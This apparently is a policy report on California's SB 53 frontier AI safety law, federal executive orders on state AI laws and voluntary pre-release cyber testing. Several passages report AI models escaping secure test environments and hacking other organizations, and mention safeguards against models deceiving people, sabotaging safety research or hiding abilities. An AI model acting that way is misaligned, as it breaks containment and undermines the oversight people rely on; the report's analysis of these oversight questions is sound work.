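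The protection is fairly strong for the employees it covers. If an employee shows that whistleblowing contributed to a dismissal or other punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway. Courts can order temporary relief while a case continues and award attorney's fees to an employee who wins. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel for reporting concerns. They must give the person who made a report monthly updates, and share reports quarterly with officers and directors, except any who are accused. The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, so the main threat to the company is a lawsuit by the employee.

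### Penalties and other deterrents

Only the attorney general can sue for the act's civil penalties. A large developer may have to pay up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, if it fails to publish or send a required document, report an incident, or follow its own framework, or if it makes a statement the act prohibits. The act does not expressly authorize the attorney general to stop a release.

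The maximum penalty of $1 million is very little for the largest developers. Anthropic's securities filing of November 2026 shows revenue of $17 billion for the third quarter, or about $128,000 a minute. At that rate, the company takes in $1 million in just under eight minutes. An earlier draft of SB 53 had a maximum of $10 million, or about 78 minutes of revenue. The Legislative Analyst's Office's *A.G. File No. 2025-034* (2026) describes a proposed ballot initiative that would have allowed fines of up to 20 percent of a company's revenue from California.

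Penalties could add up over several violations, but the act does not specify how to count violations. If a developer skips a promised safeguard and then runs the model for 100 days, it may have committed one violation or a hundred. A court would have to decide, and its count could affect the total penalty more than the $1 million limit does.

A developer may fear other consequences more than the fine. A court ruling that it lied about catastrophic risk would alarm customers and investors, and could support claims by shareholders if it had made the same false statement to them. The act also leaves other legal remedies in place, so people injured by a model could cite the developer's failure to follow its framework as evidence of negligence and seek damages that are not capped at $1 million. A public breach would also strengthen the case for a tougher law.

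All of these depend on somebody finding and proving the violation. The attorney general's office has to understand the technical evidence well enough to challenge a company that knows far more. Hirst and Hossain report in *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* that Attorney General Rob Bonta planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists" to help enforce the state's AI laws.

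### How the act defers to Washington

On incident reporting, SB 53 partly answers OpenAI's earlier complaint about a patchwork of state laws. Cal OES may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as an alternative to the state's own rules, if it meets two conditions:

- Its standards for reporting critical safety incidents are substantially equivalent to California's, or stricter.
- Its purpose is to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk.

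The federal rule doesn't have to require reports to California. A developer that wants to use it declares this to Cal OES, and then satisfies the state's incident rules by following the federal ones. If the developer breaks the federal rules, it violates SB 53. Because a guidance document can qualify, a federal standard that is voluntary elsewhere could become binding in California on any developer that chose it.

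No federal rule of this kind existed by early December 2026. The closest federal law is the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022, which covers cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, not the behaviour of AI models. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that officials still had no settled definition of a reportable incident four years after Congress passed that law. Federal testing of AI models by agreement does not require developers to report incidents. For now, developers reporting to the state have only California's own rules to follow.

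The arrangement covers only incident reports, so the act's requirements for frameworks and transparency reports and its whistleblower protections would remain in force even if the federal government adopted equivalent rules for incidents. The act does not apply where federal law preempts it or where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract, and the Department of Technology must take federal definitions into account when it reviews the thresholds. The act overrides city and county rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk if those rules were adopted in 2025 or later.

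SB 53 would also create a 14-member consortium to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster intended to give more researchers access to the computing power that AI requires. This provision is unrelated to oversight and takes effect only if the Legislature funds it.

### The first year

Anthropic, which had endorsed the bill, published *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) on December 19, less than two weeks before the law took effect. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reports that Anthropic was the first major developer to publish a compliance plan. The plan covers cyberattacks, biological and nuclear threats, and loss of control, and describes how the company would respond to an incident.

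On May 28, 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to show how its practices fit SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice. It kept this separate from its older Preparedness Framework, which remains the basis for its approach to the most serious risks and includes internal practices that go beyond the law. If SB 53 binds OpenAI to follow only the new framework, the state may not be able to penalize the company for breaking a promise that appears only in the older one. The state could still act if OpenAI made misleading statements about keeping that promise.

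The Preparedness Framework was already the subject of the first public accusation under the act. In early February, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it had rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said the framework required special safeguards to stop such a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. It alleged that OpenAI had released the model without them.

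OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It said that the extra safeguards applied only if a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). Its tests and internal experts had found that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability. The company also conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy, only indirect ones. The Midas Project pointed out that an older and weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for autonomous work, and said OpenAI should have cleared up any ambiguity before the release. Nathan Calvin of Encode read the documents and did not find them ambiguous.

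OpenAI explained its reading of the rule in the safety report released with the model. OpenAI may have done nothing wrong if this reading only clarified what the framework had always meant. But if it relaxed the rule, it was arguably a material change, which would have required OpenAI to publish a revised framework with its reasons. The act's good-faith exception may not help OpenAI, because it covers statements, not failures to follow the framework. The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

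Bonta announced an investigation of OpenAI after the Hugging Face incident, and California later sued the company. Compliance across the industry is harder to judge, because outsiders can read the frameworks and system cards but not the summaries of internal risk or the incident reports. At a hearing in August 2026, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53, Mission Local reports.

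That month OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law, which it had opposed, according to Constantin's *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026). According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, OpenAI wanted developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could get past another company's security controls and compromise its confidential information. This would fix a weakness in the act, which sets no minimum standard for how closely developers must monitor their models. Because the 15 days for reporting an incident start only when the developer discovers it, a company that monitors carelessly has less to report.

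### Rules that companies write for themselves

The main criticism of SB 53 is that the companies it regulates write most of the rules. Tyler Johnston, founder of The Midas Project, summarized the law as requiring companies to adopt a voluntary safety plan of their choice, be honest about it and not violate it. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) adds that the state has no systematic way to check whether companies follow their plans, and must rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. It quotes Newsom as saying that the bill "does a little, not enough."

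The arrangement also gives developers a reason to be vague. The attorney general can more easily enforce a promise to halt training when a particular test reaches a particular score than a promise to take "appropriate measures". The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute shows how unclear wording can help a developer, since OpenAI's defence depended on a condition that its critics could not find in the framework.

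Companies can also retreat from clear promises. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that rates AI companies on safety, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned commitments to pause development if they approached certain danger lines, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. SB 53 would require a large developer to explain such a change if the commitment was in its framework, but would not prevent the change.

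Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) reaches a similar verdict by scoring the act against ten principles for governing AI, including safety and accountability. It calls the act foundational but limited, and finds only partial or vague alignment with the principles. The Legislature never adopted those principles, so the scores are better evidence of what the act leaves out than of how well it achieves its own aims.

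Defenders reply that nobody yet knows enough to write detailed safety rules. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that mandated transparency is the right place to start with a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. A test written into law in 2025 might have been obsolete by the end of 2026. Companies that write their own frameworks can revise them as the science changes, and different companies can try different methods.

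A legal duty also applies to companies that would not act voluntarily. Lawfare gives the example of xAI, which drew criticism for opaque safety testing and for publishing little after its chatbot Grok produced antisemitic content. Once its revenue passes $500 million, such a developer must publish its methods for assessing catastrophic risk and the results. The law's minimum requirements are low, but previously there were none. The Midas Project could have made the same complaint about OpenAI in 2025, but the attorney general could not yet have enforced SB 53.

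The fullest defence of SB 53 came in November 2026 from a Carnegie Endowment team led by Scott Singer. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may lock in bad rules if they act too early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by making companies produce evidence about risks and safeguards that later laws can use. On this view, it makes little sense to judge the act as a final set of safety rules.

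Several people involved have a stake in the approach or in the industry. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, one of the writers, co-led the 2025 expert report that proposed "trust but verify" and has since joined Anthropic. Dean Ball, an adviser, has moved to OpenAI, and another writer, Michael Chen, now works for Cal OES, which runs the reporting system. These ties do not make the argument wrong, and Ziosi and colleagues are open about gaps in the law. They conclude that California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models, make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems take over building more capable successors. They also consider basic questions about how to carry out the act unsettled, including which companies it should cover and how detailed frameworks should be.

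The first two gaps count against the defence, because SB 53 was built to produce evidence and depends on evaluation and incident reports to do so. In its first year, the act did get companies to set out their methods in public. But developers write the published evidence themselves, and no state agency has the power under the act to inspect a model or order an outside test, so most of the verification in a "trust but verify" approach is still missing. The incident rules did not cover the year's best-known failure, which the public learned about because the companies involved chose to disclose it.

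The evidence argument is therefore a stronger case for starting with disclosure than for leaving out verification. Even without a settled standard of safe AI, outside auditors could have checked whether a company had run the tests its own framework promised by examining its records, much as financial auditors compare accounts with receipts. The San Francisco Public Press found that an earlier draft of SB 53 included third-party audits for this purpose, but late amendments removed them.

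Wiener defended the compromise as a meaningful bill that the governor would sign. Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) reports that he thought February was too soon to judge the law, and predicted that audit requirements could return under California's next governor. In July 2026, Illinois enacted a law modelled partly on SB 53 that adds a yearly independent audit.

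## The December 2025 federal order against state AI laws

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025, three weeks before California's SB 53 took effect. The order directs federal agencies to oppose state AI laws that the administration considers too burdensome, through lawsuits, conditions on federal grants, agency proceedings and a request to Congress. By early December 2026, the Justice Department had joined one lawsuit under the order, against Colorado, and SB 53 was still in force.

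### Two failed attempts in Congress

Trump issued the executive order after Congress had twice declined to block state AI laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a ten-year moratorium on enforcing such laws and no federal safety rules to replace them. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who chairs the Commerce Committee, rewrote the moratorium as a condition on federal broadband money so that it would fit the special rules for budget bills. The Senate removed it on July 1, 2025, by a vote of 99 to 1.

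The vote margin overstates the opposition. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, had negotiated a five-year version with Cruz and then abandoned it. The provision had no chance after that, and Cruz himself voted to remove it.

Republican leaders tried again in the autumn to preempt state AI laws, using the annual defense authorization bill, which Congress almost always passes. They gave up in early December, days before Trump signed the order. Mondaq's *White House Executive Order Moves To Restrict State AI Legislation* describes the decisions to leave preemption out of both bills as bipartisan.

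These refusals have some legal significance. In the 1952 steel seizure case, the justices noted that Congress had considered and rejected letting the government seize plants during labor disputes. A court could treat the moratorium votes similarly if a president claimed to displace state AI laws by order alone, which Trump has not done.

### What the order directs

In the text of the order, the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Trump makes three complaints about state laws. They create 50 different regimes, which are hardest on start-ups. Some of them push developers to build ideological bias into their models, and Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination is the only one he singles out. Some also regulate conduct beyond the state's borders. He wants a "minimally burdensome" national standard from Congress, and the order sets out what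 agencies should do until one exists:

- **Lawsuits.** The attorney general must set up a task force within 30 days whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws. It can argue that a law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, that existing federal regulations preempt it, or that it is unlawful for some other reason.
- **A list of state laws.** The Secretary of Commerce must publish an evaluation within 90 days that identifies "onerous" laws and refers some of them to the task force.
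- **Broadband money.** States with laws on that list lose access to part of their funding under the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD), as far as federal law allows.
- **Other grants.** Agencies must consider whether they can withhold discretionary grants from states with conflicting AI laws, unless the state agrees not to enforce those laws while it receives the money.
- **Agency rules.** The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) must consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) must explain when its ban on deceptive practices overrides state laws that make models alter truthful outputs.
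- **Legislation.** Two White House advisers must draft a proposal for Congress to preempt state AI laws that conflict with the order's policy.

The proposal to Congress must not override state laws on child safety, computing and data center infrastructure (apart from general permitting reforms), or the state's own purchase and use of AI. The White House can exempt other topics. Frontier safety is not a listed exception, although Governor Newsom's March 2026 procurement standards would probably be covered by the one for state purchasing.

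These exceptions apply only to the proposed legislation. The Justice Department could still sue over a state's child safety law, and the Commerce Department could still put it on the list.

The order does not define "onerous", but the list must at least include laws that require models to alter truthful outputs and laws that may force companies to disclose information in violation of the Constitution. SB 53 does not regulate what a model may say, but it requires companies to publish and report information, so if it is listed, the disclosure category is the more likely reason. The FCC proceeding may be a bigger threat to SB 53 in the long run, because a federal disclosure standard would cover much of what SB 53 covers. Mondaq's *March 2026* (2026), written before the list was due, named SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act among the laws the order could affect.

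### The task force and the Colorado case

Attorney General Pam Bondi created the task force on January 9, 2026, within the deadline. Her memo, the Justice Department's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), repeats the order's objection to 50 regulatory regimes. The task force's members came from the department's senior leadership, its Civil Division and the Solicitor General's office, which represents the government at the Supreme Court.

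Mondaq's *Inside The DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* contrasts this approach with airline deregulation and the Clean Air Act, where Congress overrode state rules on air fares and car emissions. The task force has to persuade a judge that each law it challenges is illegal, and developers must obey the law until then.

Its apparent first target was the Colorado law, which required developers and users of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or medical care, to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination. xAI sued on April 9, 2026, and the Justice Department joined the case two weeks later with its own complaint. According to the National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026), xAI argued that the law violated its freedom of speech and burdened interstate commerce, while the department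 argued that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection by compelling and authorizing discrimination based on race, sex and other characteristics.

The federal government's one lawsuit did not test its main argument about state AI laws. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* notes that the Justice Department's complaint did not mention effects on other states, and that its press statement did not mention the task force. An equal protection claim would be of little use against SB 53, which has no rules on discrimination.

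No court ruled on the Colorado law before the state replaced it. On May 14, Governor Jared Polis signed a narrower law that relies mainly on notifying consumers. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, complained that the new version dropped important safety and testing requirements. The lawsuits may have hastened the change, but Colorado had already postponed the original law and was reconsidering it before the Justice Department got involved.

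In the autumn the department folded the task force into a new Super Intelligence Task Force. ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse* reports that the new body took over the old one's staff and open matters. The new task force focuses mainly on foreign governments, criminal organizations and fraudsters who misuse AI. It also coordinates the department's civil lawsuits on AI, so it could still challenge a state law, but no team now works only on such challenges. By early December 2026 no federal suit over SB 53 had become public.

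### The missing list and the broadband money

The Commerce Department's list of onerous state laws was due on March 11, 2026. Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) reported in late April that the department had not released it, and no public version had appeared by early December. SB 53 is therefore not on any published federal list of such laws.

The delay has held up other parts of the order. States lose broadband money only if the list names their laws, and the FCC's 90-day deadline to open a proceeding starts only when Commerce publishes the list.

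BEAD has a budget of $42.45 billion, and about $21 billion remained after the administration approved every state's construction plans. The order threatens the "non-deployment" funds, which states can spend on things other than building networks, such as training workers or connecting patients to doctors online. New Hampshire, for example, received $18.6 million for construction and has nearly $200 million left for other purposes, according to *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* (Keith, 2026).

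In September 2026 the agency that runs the program let states spend some of the remaining money on more construction, but it postponed the rules for everything else. Those rules will also have to specify which states lose money because of their AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Some Remaining BEAD Funds to be Used on New Bidding Round* (2026). At the end of the month, a bipartisan group of six senators was still asking for the rules.

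California has since accepted its BEAD funding but disputed some of the conditions. The state still wanted to enforce its net neutrality rules and its requirement that certain phone companies serve everyone in their area (Neenan, 2026, *California Accepts BEAD Funding, But Disputes Trump White House Conditions*). The dispute concerns telecommunications law, but it suggests that California will not easily give up a law to get broadband money.

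If the administration cuts off a state's grant funding over its AI laws, the state would have a reasonable case in court. Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union told Roll Call (*State politics color reception to Trump's AI 'framework' order*, 2026) that the executive branch has limited power to change grant conditions by itself, since Congress created the program. But the threat alone can deter a legislature from passing an AI bill, because legislators cannot tell whether the bill would cost the state money.

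### The FTC and pressure on Utah

The FTC also missed its March deadline. On July 1 it voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement, under which federal law would impliedly preempt a state law like Colorado's wherever the two conflict. For example, a state might require a company to adjust a hiring model so that it recommends men and women at similar rates. If the company didn't tell users about the adjustment, the FTC could call the output deceptive, even though the company was following state law.

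EPIC replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. Even if the FTC has that authority, this argument would hardly affect SB 53, because a company can publish a safety framework and report incidents without changing its model's answers.

The White House sent Congress its legislative framework on March 20, but the administration has also lobbied states directly. In February 2026 it sent a memo opposing a Utah bill that, like SB 53, required public safety plans, incident reports and whistleblower protections. Roll Call reports that the memo called the bill "unfixable" and gave no legal reasons. The bill also required plans to protect children, a subject that the order's exceptions would leave to the states.

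This kind of pressure probably works best on Republican legislators, who have reason to stay on good terms with the president. It had little effect in New York, where Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after the order, or in Illinois, which enacted SB 315 in July 2026. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June that states were increasingly regulating AI despite the president's warning.

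### The case for federal control

David Sacks, the president's adviser on AI, argues that regulating frontier models is Congress's job because developing and selling them is interstate commerce. A company may design a model in one state, train it in another, run it on servers in a third and sell it everywhere over the internet.

The administration also regards AI as a matter of national security. When he signed the order, Trump described a race that either the United States or China would win. He said that if companies needed "50 different approvals from 50 different states, you could forget it" (Broadband Breakfast's *DOJ Launches Task Force to Challenge State AI Regulations* (2026)). The federal government has the weapons expertise that OpenAI cited against SB 1047. It also has classified intelligence that is needed to judge some of the risks and that state agencies may not be allowed to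 see.

Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump White House in 2025, has stressed the problem of one state making policy for the rest. A developer normally trains one model for the whole country, so if California requires a change in how companies build or test it, people in Texas get the changed model too, though they have no vote in California. Developers can't easily avoid the state, which has one of the world's largest economies and is home to several leading AI companies. California has enacted more AI regulations than any other state since 2016, according to The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025).

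Ball's point is the hardest for California to answer because it holds even if SB 53 is a good law. But it is weaker against a duty to disclose than against a duty of care. When OpenAI publishes its safety framework to comply with SB 53, Texans can read it too, and California has not decided for them how safe a model must be. SB 1047 came closer to deciding that for them, and California's 2026 proposals for shutdown powers might too.

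These arguments all support a federal standard. They do not show that states should stop regulating before one exists, which was the effect of the 2025 moratorium and would be the effect of successful lawsuits. Ball himself has proposed combining preemption with federal transparency duties for frontier developers.

### The case for the states

State officials of both parties have made this last point repeatedly. Forty attorneys general opposed the moratorium in May 2025, and 36 wrote to Congress that November to oppose another attempt. They accepted that Congress may set national rules, but objected to a ban on state laws while Congress had done so little. If SB 53 were no longer in force, no federal statute would require OpenAI or Anthropic to publish a safety framework or report a dangerous incident.

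Newsom took a similar position when he vetoed SB 1047. Doug Fiefia, the Republican sponsor of the Utah bill, also wants a national framework, but he thinks Congress should create it after open debate and states should be free to protect people in the meantime.

The record supports their claim that states act faster than Congress. Between September 2025 and July 2026, three large states enacted frontier safety laws. Buchanan's *AI Legislative Status* reports that by summer 2026 the only AI bill Congress had passed since January 2025 was one against sexual deepfakes and "revenge porn". At the end of July, a Senate committee postponed work on a wider package because its members could not agree.

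States can also learn from each other's laws. Illinois, for example, will try the outside audits that California dropped. If the audits prove expensive and find little, other states can leave them out.

Speed can also produce bad laws. Colorado passed its discrimination law in 2024, delayed it, and replaced it before it took effect. Supporters can say that the state corrected its own mistake without help from a federal court, but companies had already spent two years preparing for rules that never applied.

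### How different the state laws are

The order's main complaint is that state laws form a patchwork. The relevant frontier safety laws are California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. The Paypers set out New York's requirements in November 2026, and the law firm Morrison Foerster described Illinois's in July.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
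| Signed | September 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
| Takes effect | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | Start of 2027 |
| Main duties fall on | Frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue | Large frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue | Large frontier developers |
| Outside audits | None | None | Every year, starting in 2028 |

California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, while New York gives them 72 hours. Fines in California can reach $1 million per violation. New York's maximum is the same for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

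A developer can meet both deadlines by reporting within 72 hours, and it can publish one framework that covers each state's requirements, as OpenAI already does for California and the European Union. The Illinois audit is a substantial addition but doesn't conflict with the other two laws. The total burden is therefore likely to be closer to that of following the strictest rule on each point than to three times the burden of SB 53.

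Some duplication will remain. The states may define incidents differently, and their officials may interpret similar wording in different ways. A company may have to file several reports about one event during the first few days, when its engineers are busiest. SB 53's provision for equivalent federal rules does not cover reports made to New York, though California could change that with a short amendment.

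The concern for start-ups also barely applies to these three laws, since a company with $500 million in revenue is not a start-up in the usual sense. Smaller frontier developers have some duties under SB 53, but few young companies can afford to train a model above its computing threshold. Trump's remark about 50 approvals is even less accurate, because neither California nor New York requires a developer to get approval before releasing a model.

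The patchwork argument is much stronger for AI law as a whole than for frontier safety law. According to Mondaq, 38 states adopted more than 100 AI laws in 2025, on subjects including employment, health care and elections. A small company that sells hiring software in 30 states could face rules that differ from state to state. Frontier safety law might become as varied if another dozen states pass their own versions, but it had not by December 2026.

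### The interstate commerce test

The first ground for lawsuits that the order mentions is the dormant Commerce Clause. The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce among the states, and courts have long inferred from this that states may not unduly obstruct that commerce, even when Congress has not acted.

The test has two main parts. Courts almost always strike down a state law that discriminates against businesses from other states. A law that treats in-state and out-of-state businesses alike usually survives unless its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. Lawyers call this comparison *Pike* balancing, after a 1970 Supreme Court case about an Arizona rule on packing melons.

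The most important recent case is *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California voters had banned the sale of pork from pigs whose mothers lived in very small pens. California produces almost no pork, so nearly all the farmers who had to change their barns were in other states. The producers estimated that complying would raise their costs by about 9 percent. They admitted the law did not favour Californian farmers, but argued that a state may not control how people elsewhere run their farms.

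All nine justices rejected the idea that a state law is automatically invalid if it has large effects outside the state. Many ordinary laws have such effects, since a manufacturer often changes its whole product line to satisfy one big market. The producers also lost on *Pike* balancing, but only five to four, and the majority disagreed on why. Four of the five thought the producers had not shown a substantial burden on interstate commerce. Justice Amy Coney Barrett thought they had, but did not believe a court could weigh money against the moral benefit of treating animals better. The four dissenters would have let the case continue.

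A challenge to SB 53 would start from a weak position because it would be hard to portray the law as protecting local companies from outsiders. SB 53 applies equally to developers from any state, and several of the biggest, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, are based in California.

The burden is also modest. If a developer just above the revenue threshold spent $5 million a year on its framework, reports and internal reporting channel, that would be 1 percent of its revenue. The share would be far smaller for Anthropic or Google. The pork producers lost even though they had estimated a 9 percent rise in costs. Against this burden, California can cite the benefit of preventing mass casualties, and courts usually give states wide latitude to protect health and safety.

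SB 53 is more open to legal challenge than the pork law in one respect. California regulated pork sold in California, whereas SB 53 applies to anyone who trains a frontier model, and some of its duties concern models that a company uses only internally. As written, it would cover a developer based in Texas that trains a model in Tennessee and has no customers, staff or computers in California. The Supreme Court's older cases suggest that a state cannot directly regulate conduct with no connection to it. A court would probably read SB 53 to require such a connection, and the law would still apply to every major developer that does business in the state.

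Conflicting state laws could change the result. In 1959 the Supreme Court struck down an Illinois rule that trucks must have curved mudguards, partly because Arkansas required straight ones and a driver going between the two states would have had to change them on the way. Frontier developers don't yet face such a conflict, but they might if, for instance, one state required them to publish the results of a dangerous-capability test and another banned publication.

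The First Amendment may be the greater threat to SB 53, and the order tells Commerce to look for disclosure laws that violate it. In 2024 the federal appeals court that covers California blocked part of a state law that made social media companies explain how they define and handle content such as hate speech. The court considered this compelled opinion on controversial subjects. Much of what SB 53 requires companies to disclose is more factual, such as which tests they ran and who reviewed them. But a company's judgement about whether its model could cause a catastrophe is partly opinion, and a developer that wanted to fight the law would probably challenge that part first.

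### Preemption after the November 2026 elections

With no court ruling expected soon, an act of Congress is still the surest way to displace SB 53, but the November 2026 elections made a broad ban on state AI laws much less likely. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said AI and data centers had weighed heavily on their choice.

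The debate has already shifted from whether to preempt state laws to which ones to preempt. Earlier in the year, Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reported on a bipartisan draft that would have combined federal duties for large developers with a three-year ban on state laws aimed at model development. In November, Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, called instead for "floor preemption," which would override only state laws weaker than the federal one.

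Trump can still veto whatever the new Congress passes. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes, so Democrats would need many Republican votes. Democrats are also four votes short of the 60 needed to end debate on most bills in the Senate. Unless the parties reach a deal, the states will remain free to legislate.

More of them may do so. Democrats gained full control of six more state governments and won attorney general offices in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) advises companies to assess their exposure in states with new attorneys general and check that any voluntary commitments are consistent with their duties under state law.

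## The June 2026 federal order: voluntary testing before release

On June 2, 2026, six months after telling federal agencies to fight state AI laws, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which invites developers to show the government their most capable models before release. Participation is voluntary, and the order covers only one kind of danger, a model's ability to attack computer systems. The administration finished the detailed rules by early August but has refused to publish them.

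### From Mythos to the June order

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding software flaws that the company strictly limited who could use it. The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* reports that this warning sped up the administration's work on AI security. Mondaq also cites OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as a cause. Both models could find and exploit serious software vulnerabilities on a large scale without human help.

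This was awkward for a White House that had revoked President Biden's AI order on its first day. The Pentagon had also recently declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", effectively blacklisting it. By early May, officials were considering a formal government role in vetting all new models and had briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on their early plans, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026).

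Drafts of the order would have given the government access to a model for 90 days before release. Industry figures and David Sacks, the president's adviser on AI, lobbied against this. According to Jenner & Block's *New AI Executive Order*, Trump called off the signing in May after technology executives had gathered at the White House for the ceremony. He said he did not want the government to slow innovation.

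The version Trump signed in June cut the period to at most 30 days and added a clause against compulsory licensing. CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order* reports that Sacks called the shorter period "a game changer" because developers could comply without delaying their releases. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, praised the plan for classified testing but complained that the administration was redoing work it had "hastily dismantled" in 2025.

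### How section 3 works

The testing scheme is in section 3 of the order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It gave agencies 60 days, until August 1, to set up the following process:

1. Agencies develop a classified benchmark, a set of tests that measures how well AI models can carry out cyber operations.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon agency for electronic intelligence, consults other officials and decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
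3. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building is covered.
4. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
5. The developer and the government together choose the trusted partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) lead the work. The Commerce Department has only a consulting role, although its center CAISI had tested models by agreement since 2024.

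The order counts the 30 days back from release to the trusted partners, though press accounts often describe them as a review before public release. Suppose a developer plans to give a model to a group of banks and power companies on October 1, and to everyone else on November 15. The government's access could begin on September 1, 30 days before the partners get the model and 75 days before the public does. The order sets no limit on the time between the partners' access and the public's. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* warns that a model could stay with the government and a few favoured companies indefinitely. The order gives officials no power to require this, so the developer would have to agree.

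Section 3 also doesn't mention a passing score or any decision at the end of the 30 days. Section 2, which is about defence, helps explain this. It directs the Treasury to form a clearinghouse where companies and agencies share software vulnerabilities and coordinate repairs. It also tells CISA to help bodies such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to security tools, including covered models where appropriate. If a new model can find a thousand flaws in widely used software, defenders benefit from running it before attackers do. On this reading, early access mainly gives defenders a head start, and the order doesn't ask officials to decide whether a model is safe.

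The licensing clause states only that nothing in section 3 authorizes a compulsory licence or permit for developing or releasing AI models. It does not rule out restrictions under other laws, and section 5 preserves agencies' existing legal powers. The Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later, when it applied export controls to Anthropic's models. Section 5 also states that the order creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer that thinks the NSA has misjudged its model cannot sue under the order.

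It is also unclear how many models would exceed the threshold. Sacks said he and the White House had agreed that the order would apply only to a "meaningful step-change" in cyber capability, such as Mythos, and not to every new version of an existing model. The order's text does not include this limit. If the NSA set a fixed threshold just below Mythos, every later model of similar ability would exceed it, including minor updates.

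### What the order leaves out

The benchmark measures only cyber capabilities, so the order would not cover a model that could guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus but was mediocre at hacking. Unlike President Biden's 2023 order and SB 53, the June order does not address biological weapons. It also does not address loss of control. On September 10, 2026, Anthropic reported that it had shut down several potential efforts by scientists to use Claude for research that could have led to biological weapons, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

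The order also covers little of what happens inside a company. The 30-day access period depends on a planned release to partners, so it never begins if a developer keeps a powerful model for its own use. By early August, OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed that some of their models had escaped secure test environments and hacked other organizations. The order does not require developers to report such incidents. Its section on crime tells the attorney general to prioritize cases against people who use AI to break into computers, but places no duty on the companies that build the models.

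The order sets no penalties and does not require the government or developers to publish anything. Biden's order relied on the Defense Production Act to require reports, but Trump's invokes no specific statute.

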